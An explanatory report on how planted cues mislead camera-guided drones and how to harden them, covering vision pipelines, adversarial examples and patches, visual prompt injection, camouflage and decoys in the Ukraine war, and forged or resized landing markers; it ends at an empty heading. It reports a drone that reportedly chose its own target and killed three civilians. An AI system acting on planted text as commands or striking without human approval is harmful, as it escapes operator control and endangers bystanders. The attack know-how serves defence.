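# Printed codes and patterns that mislead camera-guided drones, and how to harden drones against them

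## How a drone turns images into actions, and where a planted cue enters

A camera-guided drone is an uncrewed aircraft that uses images from its own cameras to find its position, avoid obstacles, follow something or land. Software reads the images and steers the aircraft, often with no person checking each step. An outsider can therefore influence the flight without touching the drone or its radio link, by putting something in the camera's view, such as a copied landing code, a printed pattern on a roof, an umbrella or a sign. A *planted cue* is anything an outsider places in a camera's view so that an automated system acts on it. Its effect depends on which program reads the image.

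### From the camera to the motors

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), a study of drones that follow people, describes two nested control loops. The inner loop runs in the flight controller, keeps the aircraft stable and carries out navigation commands. The outer loop processes images, works out where things are and issues those commands. A planted cue enters through the outer loop, and the inner loop then flies to a waypoint computed from a false reading as it would to any other.

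Five kinds of program may read the image in the outer loop, and a given drone may carry one of them or several.

The simplest is a marker reader, which looks for a fiducial marker, a printed black-and-white code such as an AprilTag or an ArUco marker. *Precision Landing of a UAV on a Moving Platform for Outdoor Applications* (2022) explains that each marker has a preset size and a unique identity, which the drone uses to work out its position and orientation relative to the marker. QR codes look similar but are meant to carry information. *Precision Landing Using Fiducial Markers*, a project page from the aircraft maker Supernal, says that a camera has to be close and nearly square-on to read a QR code but can read a fiducial marker from much farther away and at a slant. ArduPilot's *Precision Landing and Loiter* describes a setup for one open-source autopilot in which a small companion computer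 reads the marker and sends the autopilot the remaining difference in position.

PX4, another autopilot, has a newer module called the *Vision Target Estimator (VTE)*, which is still experimental. It combines the camera's reading of the marker with satellite navigation or the planned landing waypoint 50 times a second, and discards readings that fall outside a 95% confidence interval around its prediction. It also estimates any steady offset between the marker and the satellite or waypoint position, and corrects the latter by that amount. This is sensible when satellite error causes the offset, but if somebody has moved the marker a few metres, the module could accept the marker's new position and treat the offset as ordinary satellite error.

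A detector is a neural network that draws boxes around objects in an image and labels them. Amazon uses detectors on its delivery drones to find people and animals below before the aircraft descends.

A tracker follows one chosen object from frame to frame. The operator or a detector marks the object in a first image, called the template. In each later image, a neural network proposes several boxes, each with a centre, a width, a height and a confidence score, and the tracker keeps the box with the highest score. The drone then turns to centre the box and moves forward or back to keep it at its original size. The drone thus uses box size as a proxy for distance, which Xie and colleagues call the most widely adopted method in real systems.

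A matcher compares the camera's image of the ground with a stored map, usually satellite imagery, to find the drone's position when satellite navigation fails. *Hierarchical Image Matching for UAV Absolute Visual Localization* (2025) describes a version that needs only a downward-facing camera and publicly available imagery. Some matchers compare the image and map pixel by pixel, while others find distinctive points in each and line them up; *SWA-PF* (2025) reviews both approaches. *SatFix* (2026) works from a single slanted view and returns a position and heading if the drone is within a known region.

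The vision-language model comes last. It takes images and text together and answers in text, which some drones turn into actions. *VLN on the Fly* (Tayar, Tommaselli and colleagues, 2026) describes an indoor drone that does this in separate stages. The model receives an image and an instruction, such as to go to the trash bin, and names one region in a three-by-three grid. A depth camera supplies the median distance within that region, and the software converts the region and distance into a point in space. A supervisor program accepts the point only if it lies inside a fixed flight volume and three consecutive answers agree. A planner then computes a path around obstacles, and a small network turns the path into motor commands. The drone reached the named object in 13 of 15 flights.

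Other designs merge most of these stages. Liu, You and colleagues (2026), in *OpenFlyV2*, trained one model of a billion parameters that runs on the drone and outputs 12 waypoints at a time, ten times a second. It completed 48% of 100 real flights. *VLA-AN* (2025) writes the idea of a merged model as a formula:

$$a_t = \pi(L,\; I_t^{\text{rgb}},\; I_t^{\text{depth}})$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at time $t$, $\pi$ is the model, $L$ is the operator's instruction and the two $I$ terms are the colour and depth images. Words on a wall enter through the images, and nothing in the formula marks them as coming from someone other than the operator. Tayar and colleagues argue that merging the stages also makes failures harder to locate and safety limits harder to enforce. That seems right, though a separate check can still inspect the waypoints if the model outputs them, as OpenFlyV2 does.

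### The delivery drone and the camera formula

Consider a delivery drone whose camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and which lands on a marker 0.5 m wide. A focal length in pixels is a conversion factor between real size and image size. For a flat object that faces the camera,

$$\text{pixels} = \frac{\text{focal length} \times \text{width}}{\text{distance}}$$

At 10 m the marker spans 1,000 × 0.5 / 10 = 50 pixels, and at 40 m it spans 12.5. If the code is a grid eight cells across, each cell is about six pixels wide at 10 m but only about one and a half at 40 m, where black cells are hard to tell from white ones.

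Published landing tests are consistent with this. The 14 cm tag in *Dynamic Landing of an Autonomous Quadrotor on a Moving Platform* (2019) was readable out to about 3.5 m, or 25 times its width. At the same ratio, the 0.5 m marker would be readable out to 12.5 m, though the range depends on the camera. Accuracy drops well before the code becomes unreadable. *Long-Duration Autonomy for Small Rotorcraft UAS including Recharging* (2018) used a 48 cm tag for an approach from 4 m, with an expected height error of 4.5 cm (two standard deviations), but in an actual descent the error at that height was 32 cm. Near the ground, a large marker may not fit in the frame. From half a metre up, the delivery drone's marker would span 1,000 pixels, about the full height of a typical frame, which is why some landing pads carry markers of several sizes.

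The formula also limits the attacker, whose printed pattern must be 2 m wide to span 50 pixels at 40 m. Letters 10 cm high on a sign appear 10 pixels high at 10 m and 2.5 pixels high at 40 m. A longer focal length extends the range of the markers the drone should read and the range of planted cues by the same factor.

Marker readers and trackers use the formula in reverse to calculate distance from an object's width in pixels. The calculation depends on the object's real width, which they cannot check from a single image. A half-size copy of the landing marker therefore looks twice as far away as it is.

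The example is simpler than current commercial practice. GeekWire recalls that Jeff Bezos talked about printed-out delivery targets in 2016, and Retail Insight Network reports that Amazon's earlier drones needed a QR code on the ground. In May 2025 the company replaced the code with a digital map stored on the drone, according to PPC Land (2025). Its drones now hover about 13 feet (4 m) up and check that the area is clear before releasing the package. Wing's *Our commitment to a safer way to deliver* describes an aircraft that lowers the package on a tether from about 25 feet and then returns to a charging pad. Landing by marker probably matters most today at such pads and on drones built around the open-source autopilots.

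### Four effects of a planted cue

| Effect | Component that the cue must reach | What it would mean for the delivery drone |
|---|---|---|
| An object is missed | Detector | A person under the drone gets no box |
| An object is misnamed | Detector or vision-language model | A parked car gets the label of a clear surface |
| The drone is drawn to a wrong place or distance | Marker reader, tracker, matcher or vision-language model | It lands on a copied marker in the next garden |
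| The drone carries out a command | Vision-language model | Words on a sign make the planner divert the flight |

Missing or mislabeling an object changes the flight only if the drone's software acts on the label. Amazon's drones run stereo vision, which measures shape and distance, alongside trained models. A pattern that kept the models from labeling a person should still leave a person-shaped obstacle in the stereo data. If a drone had only a detector, the same pattern could let it descend even though a person was below.

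A drone can misjudge distance when a pattern changes the size of the box its tracker draws around a target. Suppose the delivery drone's camera follows a person 0.5 m wide from 10 m, so the correct box is 50 pixels wide. If a pattern makes the tracker draw the box at half that width, the controller sees 25 pixels and moves the drone forward to restore 50. If the pattern keeps halving the box, the drone settles at 5 m.

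A matcher is harder to mislead with a printed sheet. From 100 m up, each pixel in the delivery drone's image covers 10 cm of ground, so a half-metre sheet spans only five pixels. An outsider would presumably have to change the appearance of a much larger area, as snow does.

A planted cue can work as a command only if the drone has a component that turns language into action. When a vision-language model treats text planted in a scene as an instruction, researchers call it *visual prompt injection*. A planted code can have nearly the same effect on a marker reader if the software links that code to an action such as landing, but the attacker can trigger only actions that the designers have already linked to codes.

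### Adversarial examples

Neural networks have a weakness that marker readers, which use conventional image processing, do not share in the same form. An attacker can compute an image that the network gets wrong. Let $x$ be an image written as a list of pixel values, $f$ the model, $y$ the correct answer and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for a change $d$ that solves

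$$\max_{d}\; L\big(f(x+d),\,y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert d \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model while the images stay fixed. The attack holds the model fixed and raises the loss by adjusting the image, and it can use the same calculus: the gradient of the loss gives, for every pixel, the direction that does most harm.

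Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues discovered the effect and coined the term *adversarial examples* in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They set up the search the other way round, looking for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. Changes averaging 0.0065, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), made an image classifier label a whole set of unrelated photographs as ostriches. On handwritten digits, random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left half of the answers correct, while computed changes about one sixteenth as large left none correct.

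Some of the altered images also fooled networks that were not used to compute the alterations. Between 2% and 87% of the altered digit images fooled a second network, depending on the pair.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the weakness to the largely linear way in which networks add up their inputs, which lets many tiny changes, each in the harmful direction, sum to a large one. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attributed it to the data. They argued that a model learns any statistical feature that helps to predict the label, whether or not people can see it. Some of these features are useful on ordinary images, but a small change to the image reverses their link with the label. To test this, they slightly altered each training image until a standard model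 assigned it to another class, then labelled it as that class. To a person, the whole new set looked mislabelled. A fresh model trained on it still classified ordinary test images with good accuracy, so the invisible changes must have carried real information about the classes.

That experiment is hard to explain away, but its authors acknowledge that it does not account for every case. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the brittle features are, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes samples that exploit them from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one particular set of model weights. The difference matters to a defender because two models trained on similar data will probably learn similar brittle features, so an attack that exploits those features in one model may work on the other. An attack that exploits a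 blind spot in a single set of weights will probably work less often on other models.

Transfer matters because it lets an attacker work without seeing the victim's model. In a *white-box attack*, the attacker knows the model's internals and can compute gradients directly. Xie and colleagues point out that buying the same drone and reverse-engineering it may be enough to get this knowledge. In a *black-box attack*, the attacker lacks this knowledge and either computes the pattern on substitute models, hoping it transfers, or improves it by trial and error using the victim model's outputs. A defence that withstands only black-box attacks relies partly on the model staying secret, and it loses that protection once someone reverse-engineers one drone.

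Someone standing on the ground cannot practically make a slight change to every pixel in a camera's image. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) avoided this problem by changing the limit on $d$ so that the attacker may alter pixels as much as desired, but only inside a small area. The result is an *adversarial patch*, a printed pattern computed to make a vision model err wherever the pattern appears in view. The paper's patch was the first universal one, meaning that it did not depend on the rest of the scene. In one test, a classifier identified a banana on a table with 97% confidence, but reported a toaster with 99% confidence after the printed patch was placed beside the banana. An ordinary picture of a toaster, used as a control, was far less effective at fooling the classifier than the computed patches.

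Whether a patch worked depended much on its size. A patch meant for an unseen model had to be considerably larger than one computed for a known model, and against a commercial phone app the print worked only when it filled a significant part of the image. By the camera formula, a patch's area in the image shrinks with the square of distance. In a frame of a million pixels, a half-metre patch fills 0.25% at 10 m and about 0.016% at 40 m. For a detector, the patch's share of the object probably matters more than its share of the frame. The share of the object stays constant as the drone approaches, but a distant patch still has too few pixels to carry fine detail.

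### Copied codes, computed patterns and unfamiliar scenes

Three causes of error look the same from the ground but need different remedies. One is a valid code used dishonestly. If a neighbour copies the delivery drone's landing marker, the marker reader decodes the copy and measures its position correctly. Training on more pictures will not help, because the image processing already works. The drone needs some proof that the code belongs where it lies. Planted text is similar, since the model may read the words correctly and go wrong only in treating them as an order.

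A computed pattern, by contrast, exploits specific features or blind spots of a model. It may become less effective when the model changes, but an attacker who learns of the change can compute a new one.

Making something look unfamiliar requires no computation. Engineers call an image *out of distribution* if it is unlike the images a model was trained on, such as a car under a tarpaulin, a marker half covered by snow, or a person seen from straight above when the model learned from street photographs. An attacker can create such a scene on purpose, but models also make mistakes when there is no attacker. When Tayar and colleagues had their model search for a fire extinguisher that was absent from the frames, it correctly detected nothing in 66% of them. In most of the others, it selected the area containing the trash bin.

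A control can show whether a drone erred because a pattern was computed to mislead it or only because the pattern was unfamiliar. Testers replace the suspect pattern with an arbitrary one of the same size, colours and position. If the error remains, the computation was not the cause. Failures in the field rarely come with such a control. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) describes combat footage in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle and then struck a pile of debris. The cause may have been a planted cue, an unfamiliar scene or a software fault.

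## What the reports from Ukraine establish

Both armies in the war in Ukraine fly drones that use cameras to recognise vehicles or terrain, and both set out objects that could mislead such drones. The evidence is mostly photographs from social media, statements by the two sides and comments by outside experts.

A dated photograph or satellite image is enough to document an object. Documenting the intent behind it requires an order, a manual or a statement from the people who put it there. An outsider's guess is weaker evidence, because a strange object may have several purposes or none that involves a camera. Measuring an effect requires comparing how often drones find or hit things with and without the cue, under similar conditions.

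The last question is hard to answer even with good records. Fast Company's *Russia is using a World War I camouflage design* (2026) recalls how the British navy painted ships in geometric "dazzle" patterns so that submarine crews would misjudge their course and distance. The Admiralty's 1918 analysis found mixed results. Submarines attacked dazzle ships in 1.47% of sailings and plain ships in 1.12%, but 43% of the dazzle ships hit by torpedoes sank, compared with 54% of the plain ones. An American tally counted 78 plain merchant ships sunk and 18 painted ones, but loss rates can't be calculated from it without knowing how many ships of each kind were at sea. The reports from Ukraine don't include even a tally of this kind.

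### Tyres, paint, mannequins and tarpaulins

A satellite image of 28 August 2023 shows a Russian Tu-95MS bomber at the Engels-2 air base with tyres on its wings and fuselage. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, recalls that his outlet, The War Zone, suggested at the time that the tyres were meant to confuse Ukrainian missiles and drones that compare the camera's view with a stored image of the target. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models have difficulty identifying a plane when there are tyres on top of its wings.

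Newdick treats Moore's remark as confirmation of the Russian purpose, which seems too strong. Moore was discussing AI models and data sets, and she is a credible source on how such models behave. But the remark, as Newdick quotes it, includes no error rate, no evidence of what Russian commanders intended and no example of a Ukrainian weapon that missed.

Russia has also painted the outlines of aircraft on its airfields. In RUSI's *Russia painted fake fighter jets at its airfields, new satellite images show*, Justin Bronk, an airpower expert at the London think tank, says the outlines are likely false targets for attack drones with simple cameras. Unlike the tyres, which would make a model miss a real aircraft, the outlines would make it report one where there is only concrete. Bronk's explanation is plausible, but he inferred it from the pictures.

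Photographs of Russian trucks painted black and white began to circulate at the end of May 2026. Khomenko, in *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*, cites a report of 30 May about one KamAZ truck. By 1 June, Newdick had found pictures of two makes of truck and two patterns, one of roughly straight stripes and one of leaf-like swirls. Both patterns extended over the wheels and tyres.

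The evidence of intent is somewhat better for the zebra paint than for the tyres. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) quotes a Russian military blogger who described the paint as an attempt to confuse the guidance systems of enemy drones. A Russian blogger also identified the drone as the Hornet, a US-made aircraft that Ukraine uses to attack supply trucks. The bloggers are closer to the Russian army than a foreign analyst is, but they do not speak for it.

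Reports of mannequins appeared in November 2026. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* (2026) relays a Moscow Times story about photographs of pickup trucks carrying uniformed dummies beside mock machine guns. The scenes imitate the mobile crews that Russia posts along its supply roads to shoot down drones. Exilenova+, a Ukrainian monitoring channel, also reported mannequins in small shelters and dugouts beside the highways. UNN says the dummies are probably meant to distract drones with machine vision, but that there are no reliable data on their effectiveness. The supposed benefit, according to Miller's *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* (2026), is that a system that mistakes a mannequin for a soldier wastes ammunition on it.

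A decoy such as a mannequin is poor evidence that its builders had AI in mind, because it could just as well fool a person watching a blurred video feed. Armies used decoys long before drones carried detectors, and both sides in this war still build them to fool people. The Russian state newspaper Российская газета, in *Без права на ошибку* (2026), describes heat lures, a plywood and canvas dummy, and fake radio emitters that Ukrainian forces placed to distract Russian drone operators. The newspaper says the operators recognize these as decoys.

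The claim that people in the city of Zaporizhzhia cover gas tanks with tarpaulins to mislead drones has the least support. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone flew at propane tanks at a gas station there, hit a wall before it reached them and killed three civilians, according to *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026), an article based on reporting by the New York Times. Yildirim does not mention any covers. Tarpaulins would be a natural precaution, since they change the tanks' outline and colour, but the claim should count as unconfirmed until a photograph or a named witness turns up.

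### Printed codes

Eight web searches (five in English, two in Russian and one in Ukrainian) found no report of a QR code, ArUco marker or AprilTag misleading a drone in the war in Ukraine. They cannot rule out an incident that nobody published or that appeared only in a small Telegram channel.

Few cases are also to be expected for a technical reason, because the strike drones in these reports navigate by terrain and look for vehicles. Software that does not decode markers should treat a QR code like any other black-and-white square. Codes matter to drones that use them to land, such as the delivery drone with its half-metre marker. Ferra.ru's *Российские инженеры создали ИИ-систему для посадки дронов с точностью до сантиметра* describes a Russian landing aid in which a camera finds markers on a pad and a small computer corrects the descent. A copied marker could threaten such an aircraft,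 and the absence of cases among strike drones is little evidence about that risk.

QR codes appear in two stories from the war, but in both the code targets a person's phone. On 4 November 2026 Robert Brovdi, commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, reported that Ukrainian troops had shot down a Shahed, a Russian long-range attack drone, carrying a warhead and a bundle of leaflets. He warned that QR codes on the leaflets could lead to phishing sites or infect phones with malware, according to UA.News' *Photo*. *A Kyiv-bound Shahed carried a warhead and leaflets* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that one leaflet promoted a "Ukrainian" brigade in Russia's army. N1's *Nova taktika* notes that the Kyiv Independent could not verify Brovdi's claims when it reported them.

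The other story comes from the Russian side. NEWS.ru's *ВСУ начали сбрасывать российским бойцам купюры со «взрывными» QR-кодами* reports a company commander's claim that Ukrainian drones drop banknotes with QR codes, and that a soldier who scans one with his phone gives away his position. In both stories the drone only delivers the code.

| Case | Object documented? | Intent documented? | Effect measured? |
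|---|---|---|---|
| Tyres on bombers, 2023 | Yes, by satellite image | No, outsiders infer it | No; Moore says models have difficulty but gives no figures |
| Aircraft painted on airfields | Yes, by satellite images | No, Bronk infers it | No |
| Dazzle paint on trucks, from May 2026 | Yes, by photographs of two makes of truck | Partly, through Russian bloggers | No |
| Mannequins and dummy guns, November 2026 | Yes, by photographs from monitoring channels | No, UNN infers it | No |
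| Tarpaulins over gas tanks, Zaporizhzhia | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | No |
| Printed code that diverts a drone | No case found | No case found | No case found |

Researchers have measured the effect of computed patterns in controlled tests, but those results do not apply to the painted trucks. The reports contain no claim that anyone computed the stripes to fool a particular model. On present evidence, the paint is meant to make a truck look unfamiliar.

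### How much the drones decide alone

An attack involves finding possible targets, choosing one, approving the strike and steering the drone on its final approach. A drone may do some of these steps alone while a person does the rest.

*Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on dozens of interviews and describes Ukraine's use of AI in drones around the end of 2024. Software helped drones recognise targets, follow them and navigate, but people made the decisions to attack. Ukraine began to buy 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly two million drones in total. In 2025 the Institute for the Study of War found that drones with machine vision still could not tell targets apart without human help.

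The Lupynis-10-TFL-1, from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, is a small drone that a pilot flies by live video until an onboard computer takes over for the final 500 metres. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* describes an unarmed test that its reporters watched. The pilot selected an old car moving along a dirt road, and a red flash showed that the drone had locked on. He then let go of the control stick, and the drone flew itself to the car. Paint that confuses a detector would matter little here, because a person had already found the target, but a pattern that made the tracker lose the car or misjudge its size could still matter during the final 500 metres.

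The Hornet seems to automate the search as well. According to RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, the drone's software may flag an object, an operator selects it, and the drone then dives at it without further steering, so one person could oversee several aircraft. Brave1, a Ukrainian initiative that promotes military technology, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strike.

Dmitry Kuzyakin, chief designer at a Russian drone centre, disputes this. In June, Lenta.ru's *Стало известно об «игнорировании» американскими БПЛА российских средств РЭБ* (2026) reported his claim that the Hornet decides to strike without a person. In October he said that the aircraft runs preset navigation and recognition algorithms, not "smart AI", according to Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026). Both statements could be true, since a preset algorithm can pick a target. But the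 June report cites no recovered software or flight record, and Kuzyakin has as much interest in his version as Brave1 has in its own. The operator-confirmed account is slightly better supported.

The Ukrainian Defence Ministry's descriptions of its mid-range strike drones leave the operator's role unclear. According to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*, an operator flies the drone to a designated area, where onboard systems take over navigation, pick out military equipment, put a tracking marker on it and guide the dive. Delo.ua's *Дроны с машинным зрением* reports the ministry's assurance that a person makes the final decision on the target and the strike. Both descriptions can be true if the operator approves the marked object before jamming cuts the radio link. If the link fails earlier, the attack either stops or continues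 without a person's approval.

Discussions of Russian drone autonomy often mention a strike drone called the V2U. Euromaidan Press' *New Russian AI drones outsmart Ukraine's electronic warfare* relays an account by Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian communications expert, of AI-equipped drones "of unknown type" that first appeared in Sumy in February 2025 and later spread to eastern Ukraine. These may have been V2Us, but the description is not detailed enough to confirm that or to show how much the drones decided without an operator. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* finds that Russia is moving toward autonomous decisions step by step.

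The strike of 6 July in Zaporizhzhia is the strongest reported case of a drone that chose its own target. According to Yildirim, several experts consulted by the New York Times called the system experimental and said that the AI, not a human commander, made the final decision. Ukrainian officials found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for running neural networks, in the debris. The computer alone is weak evidence of this, because a drone that follows a target chosen by its pilot also needs an onboard computer. The software is better evidence. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators found the object-recognition code unencrypted and still readable. Russia has not acknowledged the incident, so the attribution rests on Ukrainian investigators and the experts who assessed their findings.

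Readable code is also a security weakness, because an attacker who recovers the model from a wreck can use it to design white-box attacks. CSIS notes that Ukrainian developers encrypt their onboard software to make reverse engineering difficult. Civil operators have the same reason to encrypt theirs, since their drones can also come down where strangers could recover them.

### The dispute over dazzle paint

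Two of the experts who spoke to RFE/RL expect the paint to work, at least at first. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, says a detector learns to link colours, patterns, textures and gradients with labels. If its training images don't include the dazzle patterns, he says, they would "certainly" affect its performance. He adds that weapons developers deliberately keep the training narrow so that a model trained to find military buses doesn't apply the same label to school buses. This presumably also makes the model more likely to miss a repainted truck.

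Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, says that the paint makes trucks look unlike the images the model was trained on. He expects the benefit to be brief, because developers would retrain the model on thousands of images of painted trucks. The Russians would then change the paint, and the cycle would start again. His Radionavigation Laboratory published the comment as *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026). The title states the effect as fact, but Humphreys is predicting it from how such models work and reports no test on a painted truck.

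One of the doubters' three objections concerns the thermal camera, which detects engine heat. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, told Modern Ghana's source team that unfamiliar paint can break recognition but would offer very little protection if the drone relies mainly on heat. Fast Company calls dazzle useless against thermal sensors. Nick Reynolds of RUSI thinks the result depends on how the drone combines its cameras, and on whether the paint lowers the truck's heat signature or comes with thermal camouflage.

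An invented example shows how much the second camera could matter. Suppose the paint raises the share of trucks that a colour-camera detector misses from 10% to 60%, while a thermal detector independently misses 20% with or without the paint. If the drone reacts when either detector finds a truck, the share of trucks that escape rises from 2% to 12%. On a drone with only the colour camera, 60% would escape.

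Another objection is that the paint does not fool human operators. Humphreys himself says that a person can easily see through the disguise, and Newdick points out that a striped truck is far more conspicuous to human eyes than a green one. Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) stated in July that remote operators still fly the battlefield drones. An operator who follows one video feed throughout will probably notice a zebra-striped truck, but one who oversees several Hornets and looks up only when the software flags an object may never see a truck that the software has missed. Newdick likewise assumes that the paint is meant for the search phase, before anyone has picked a target.

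The remaining objection is that the paint will not mislead newer models. A Russian blogger quoted by Modern Ghana thought the paint was unlikely to affect modern algorithms, though he said only combat would show whether it did. His doubt is notable because his own side uses the paint, but he gives no evidence about the models. The Ukrainian ministry's claim that its drones distinguish real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat also supports the objection, but the ministry has published no figures, and the paint changes surface texture.

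Any such camera has a range beyond which it records a truck's overall tone but loses the pattern on it. With the delivery drone's camera, a truck 8 m long spans 80 pixels at 100 m, and a stripe 30 cm wide spans three. At 1 km, which CSIS gives as the average range for target recognition in combat, the truck spans eight pixels and the stripe a third of one, so the stripes blur into grey. Attack drones probably carry longer lenses, which would keep the stripes visible from farther away.

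Humphreys's forecast of a real but short-lived effect fits the evidence best. How long the effect lasts depends on how fast developers can collect pictures and retrain their models, and Ukraine is well placed to do both. Delo.ua describes a state platform with five million annotated frames from the battlefield and another with thermal images and images taken in different weather and at different times of day. CSIS adds that Ukrainian companies favour small models that they can retrain quickly. But Newdick thinks it is unclear how hard it would be to overcome an endless supply of new patterns, and the two designs in the first photographs show how easily the paint can be varied. Brave1 told RFE/RL that Russian forces keep testing new camouflage and that "we are continuously adapting too", but declined to discuss specifics. Brave1 thus confirmed that it takes the camouflage seriously enough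 to respond to it, but did not say whether any drone has missed a painted truck.

Marijan warns that retraining a system too aggressively on one pattern may make it flag civilian objects with similar markings, such as vehicles with logos and buildings with printing on them. Newdick argues that a drone could learn to hunt the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. His argument is weak for the roads where these attacks take place, because RFE/RL reports that military and civilian vehicles share those roads.

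Even a low false-alarm rate could do great harm there. Suppose that 10,000 vehicles use a road and ten of them are painted military trucks. A retrained detector that flags nine of the ten and 0.5% of the other vehicles would produce nine real targets and about 50 false ones. Developers who measure only the share of painted trucks it finds would record a 90% success rate and overlook the 50 false targets.

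## Securing the codes a drone is built to read

An exact copy of a landing marker passes every test a marker reader applies, so protection has to come from checks outside the reader.

### From dark squares to a position

AprilTag and ArUco markers are both black squares containing a grid of black and white cells, and software reads them in much the same way, starting with a search for dark four-sided shapes. *AprilTag* (Olson, 2011) computes how sharply and in which direction the brightness changes at every pixel, groups neighbouring pixels where the change is similar, and fits a straight line to each group. It then searches for four lines that form a closed shape that is darker inside than outside. The search allows a gap between two lines of up to twice the line's length plus five pixels, so it can still find a tag when an edge is partly hidden. It finds nearly all the tags, along with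 many false shapes that later steps discard.

ArUco finds the same shapes differently. Its detector, described in *Automatic generation and detection of highly reliable fiducial markers under occlusion* (Garrido-Jurado, Muñoz-Salinas and colleagues, 2014), compares each pixel with its surroundings to get a pure black-and-white image, traces the outlines in it and keeps those with four corners.

A square seen at a slant looks lopsided, so the software next corrects the perspective. It computes a homography, a three-by-three matrix that converts points on the flat marker into points in the image, and uses it to find where each cell should appear.

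The detector then converts each cell to a bit. AprilTag uses the tag's border to estimate how black and white look in the current light, allowing for a shadow across part of the tag, and sets the threshold halfway between them. ArUco corrects the marker's image for perspective, gives each cell the value of most of its pixels, and rejects the candidate if its border is not black.

The reader compares the resulting bits, in all four rotations, with a dictionary of valid codes, since a drone may arrive from any side. The number of cells in which two patterns differ is their *Hamming distance*. If all codes in the dictionary are at least $d$ cells apart, the reader can correct up to $\lfloor (d-1)/2 \rfloor$ wrong cells, because the damaged pattern is closer to its own code than to any other. One of Garrido-Jurado and colleagues' dictionaries has 30 markers that are at least 12 cells apart, which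 allows five corrections.

Finally, the software works out the camera's position and orientation from the marker's outline, the focal length and the marker's real width, which is a setting. Universal Robots' *AprilTag Detection*, a guide for robot arms, gives a default width of 3 cm and tells users to change it if they print another size. If a printer shrinks a tag to 94% of its intended size to fit the page and nobody corrects the setting, the software will calculate a distance of 10.6 m when the camera is 10 m away.

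A forger can use a QR code to give a drone content that the operator never wrote, because the code has room for hundreds of bytes and can hold the coordinates, link or instruction itself. A fiducial marker carries perhaps 12 bits, according to Olson, and supplies only a number that the drone looks up in its own table.

### Error correction and forgery

One widely used AprilTag family has 36 data cells and 587 codes, any two of which differ in at least 11 cells. Suppose the reader finds a false four-sided shape whose cells are random, and it tolerates up to two wrong cells. Each code then has one exact match, 36 patterns with one wrong cell and 630 with two, or 667 acceptable patterns in all. With four rotations, the chance that the reader accepts the random shape is

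$$P = \frac{4 \times 587 \times 667}{2^{36}} \approx 0.000023$$

or about 2 in 100,000. If the reader corrected five cells instead of two, the chance would rise to about 1.5%, so generous correction has a price even without an attacker.

A drone makes far fewer false readings if it accepts only the code it expects. Suppose the delivery drone's camera sees 20 false shapes in each of 1,800 frames during a one-minute descent. If these 36,000 shapes were independent random patterns, they would produce on average about 0.8 false readings of some code, but only 0.0014 of the pad's own code. Real scenes are less random because they often contain simple shapes such as stripes and solid squares. Olson therefore removed codes that consist of a few rectangles. He tested the remaining codes on 180,829 photographs that contained no tags, and the rate of false readings was lower than predicted for random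 patterns.

None of this hinders a forger, because a copied marker has no wrong cells and the reader accepts it whenever the camera has a clear view of it. Error correction even helps the forger slightly, since a creased or muddy copy still works.

Copying a tag takes little skill. ROS Index's *AprilTag 3*, an entry in a public catalogue of robot software, links to ready-made images of the tags, and the APRIL Robotics Laboratory, which maintains the system, says an ordinary printer can print them. Keeping the pad's number secret would not help for long, because anyone who can see the pad can read it. A newer reader would not help either, because Wang and Olson (2016), in *AprilTag 2*, redesigned the software that finds the tags but left the coding scheme unchanged.

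### What a copy of the wrong size does

A forger can also choose the size of the copy. The delivery drone expects a marker 0.5 m wide. From 10 m, a copy 1.0 m wide spans 1,000 × 1.0 / 10 = 100 pixels, and the drone computes a distance of 1,000 × 0.5 / 100 = 5 m. In general,

$$\text{believed distance} = \text{true distance} \times \frac{\text{expected width}}{\text{actual width}}$$

The drone also misjudges how far it is to the side of the marker, because it uses the same wrong distance to calculate this. If it is 2 m to the side of the large copy, it calculates 1 m.

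Both errors shrink as the drone approaches, so it would still reach the copy, but any action that the software ties to a particular height would happen at the wrong height. Above the 1.0 m copy, a drone that stops its motors at 20 cm would stop them at 40 cm and drop the rest of the way. A small copy is probably more dangerous. Above one 0.25 m wide, the drone would estimate its height at twice the true value, so if it is meant to start braking at 2 m, it would start at 1 m.

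### Published attacks

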